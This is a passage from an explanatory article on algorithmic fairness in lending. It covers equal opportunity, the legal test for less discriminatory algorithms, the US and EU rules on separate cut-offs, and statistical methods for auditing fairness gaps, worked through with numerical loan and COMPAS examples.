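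However, these figures imply that the second rule accepts a smaller share of the Black borrowers who would repay. It makes acceptance equally reliable in the two groups by applying a stricter standard to the group that had fewer good scores. A lender that adopted this criterion to help Black borrowers would have the opposite effect, so it should check true positive rates even if they aren't its target.

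### Less discriminatory algorithms

US disparate-impact law instead tests whether the lender could have served its business just as well with less disparity. A plaintiff first shows that a neutral-looking policy affects groups differently. The defendant may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then point to an alternative that serves the need equally well with less disparity. When the policy is an algorithm, lawyers call this alternative a less discriminatory algorithm.

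Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measure disparity by the difference in acceptance rates, as courts usually do, and usefulness by TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on false positives. They find the feasible region for someone who knows every outcome. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an equally useful rule with no disparity exists exactly when the current rule's usefulness is at most

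1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₀/n₋) × (difference in base rates),

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters.

With λ = 1, this limit is 0.667 in the loan example. The rule that accepts both high types has a usefulness of only 0.467, so a defendant could not claim that differing base rates alone make the disparity unavoidable. But the lender doesn't know the outcomes, and the most useful rule with equal acceptance rates that relies only on what the lender knows has a usefulness of 0.258. Laufer and colleagues warn that an alternative in their region may not be available in practice. Their result rules out the defence based on arithmetic but not one based on the lender's information. The arithmetical defence would never work for equal opportunity, since perfect foresight closes that gap without reducing usefulness.

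They also show that deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists can be computationally very hard (NP-complete). This is because the rule must accept or refuse each type outright, which makes the problem similar to picking numbers from a list to reach an exact total. If the rule can instead use lotteries to accept some types with a set probability, the problem becomes a linear program. Even without lotteries, a firm with full information can efficiently find a rule very close to the best one, so computational difficulty is a weak excuse for not searching.

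In a simple search, Laufer and colleagues retrained the same kind of model 100 times on resampled data and kept the version with the smallest disparity on separate evaluation data. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the disparity on new data by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no significant change in usefulness. For random forests, disparity fell by 1 point and usefulness rose slightly. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, they found no significant reduction in disparity.

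Firms that search will also reject some models that later turn out to be less discriminatory. On the Adult dataset, the model they kept was the best of the 100 on new data in 30% to 73% of trials, depending on the method. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a firm merely for considering and rejecting such a model. They also argue that past data can't settle whether an alternative is better. A rule that accepted exactly the repayers in the old data and everyone in the new data would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. Courts have to judge how an alternative would perform on future applicants.

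### Legal limits on these options

The formulas for equal opportunity generally require a different cut-off for each group, which US law rarely allows. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction, so lenders cannot use separate cut-offs for such groups, with narrow exceptions. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, explicitly bans different cut-off scores on tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

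Disparate-impact law has become less certain. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII has explicitly provided for this liability since 1991. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly provide for it, and in late 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it from the regulation that implements the act. State law may still apply. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey, which issued guidance in January 2025, among the authorities that have told firms to look for less discriminatory algorithms.

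In the European Union, Directive 2000/43/EC covers race and ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113/EC covers sex in access to goods and services. Both prohibit direct discrimination, so separate cut-offs for each group are hard to defend unless they qualify as positive action, which the directives let member states permit. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lender would struggle to show that its rule is necessary if another rule served the same aim with less disadvantage, so lenders in the EU also have reason to look for alternatives.

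None of these laws makes equal true positive rates the test of discrimination, but they affect which targets a lender can reach. When a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, a lender that sees only whether an applicant is high or low earns most by accepting all the high applicants. It gains 120 and has true positive rates of 0.667 and 0.889, so it meets the minimum of 2/3 without separate cut-offs. To equalise the rates, it would have to ignore the form and refuse everyone. If it asked all applicants the new question, and this identified only the 50 people in 0-low, it could accept them as well, which would bring both rates to 0.889 and the gain to 140. Where the law forbids separate cut-offs, better questions may be the only way to equalise the rates without levelling down.

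Mittelstadt and colleagues say that US courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, including the closure of Jackson's pools, but they describe its status in EU law as much more complex. A lender therefore shouldn't assume that a lawful way of reaching equality is a good one.

### Checking the target with an audit

Once the classifier is in use, an auditor has to check it from a sample of applicants. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Testing whether the gap is exactly zero isn't much use, since a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial gap. Their method calculates a lower confidence bound for the gap and certifies a violation only if the bound is above the tolerance.

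The same method applies to equal opportunity. Suppose an audit of 1,000 applicants, with outcomes known for all of them, finds true positive rates of 0.667 among 180 repayers in group 0 and 0.889 among 360 in group 1. The measured gap of 0.222 has a standard error of about 0.039, so the 95% lower bound is 0.222 − 1.645 × 0.039, or about 0.158. The auditor can certify that the gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, but not a tolerance of 0.2. If the true gap were 0.15, the auditor would need about 4,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of certifying that it exceeds 0.1.

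Tang and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, comparing reoffending rates among Black and white defendants labelled high-risk. The rate was higher for Black defendants, with a 90% lower bound of 2.51 percentage points on the difference. This is enough to certify a violation at a tolerance of 1 point, but not at 3 points.

This bound is probably too high. The theory requires error in the reference group's rate to be negligible, but Tang and colleagues estimated the white defendants' rate from the same limited records. In the audit of 1,000 applicants, treating group 0's rate as exact would raise the lower bound from 0.158 to 0.195, because group 0 has fewer repayers and so contributes most of the uncertainty. An auditor comparing two groups should include the sampling error of both.

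Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings. These tests catch more real violations but raise more false alarms. In simulated audits of 26 groups, with normally distributed data and every group's gap exactly at the tolerance, the strict test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. A lender could reasonably use a more sensitive test to decide where to look more closely, while a regulator that imposes penalties should use the strict one.
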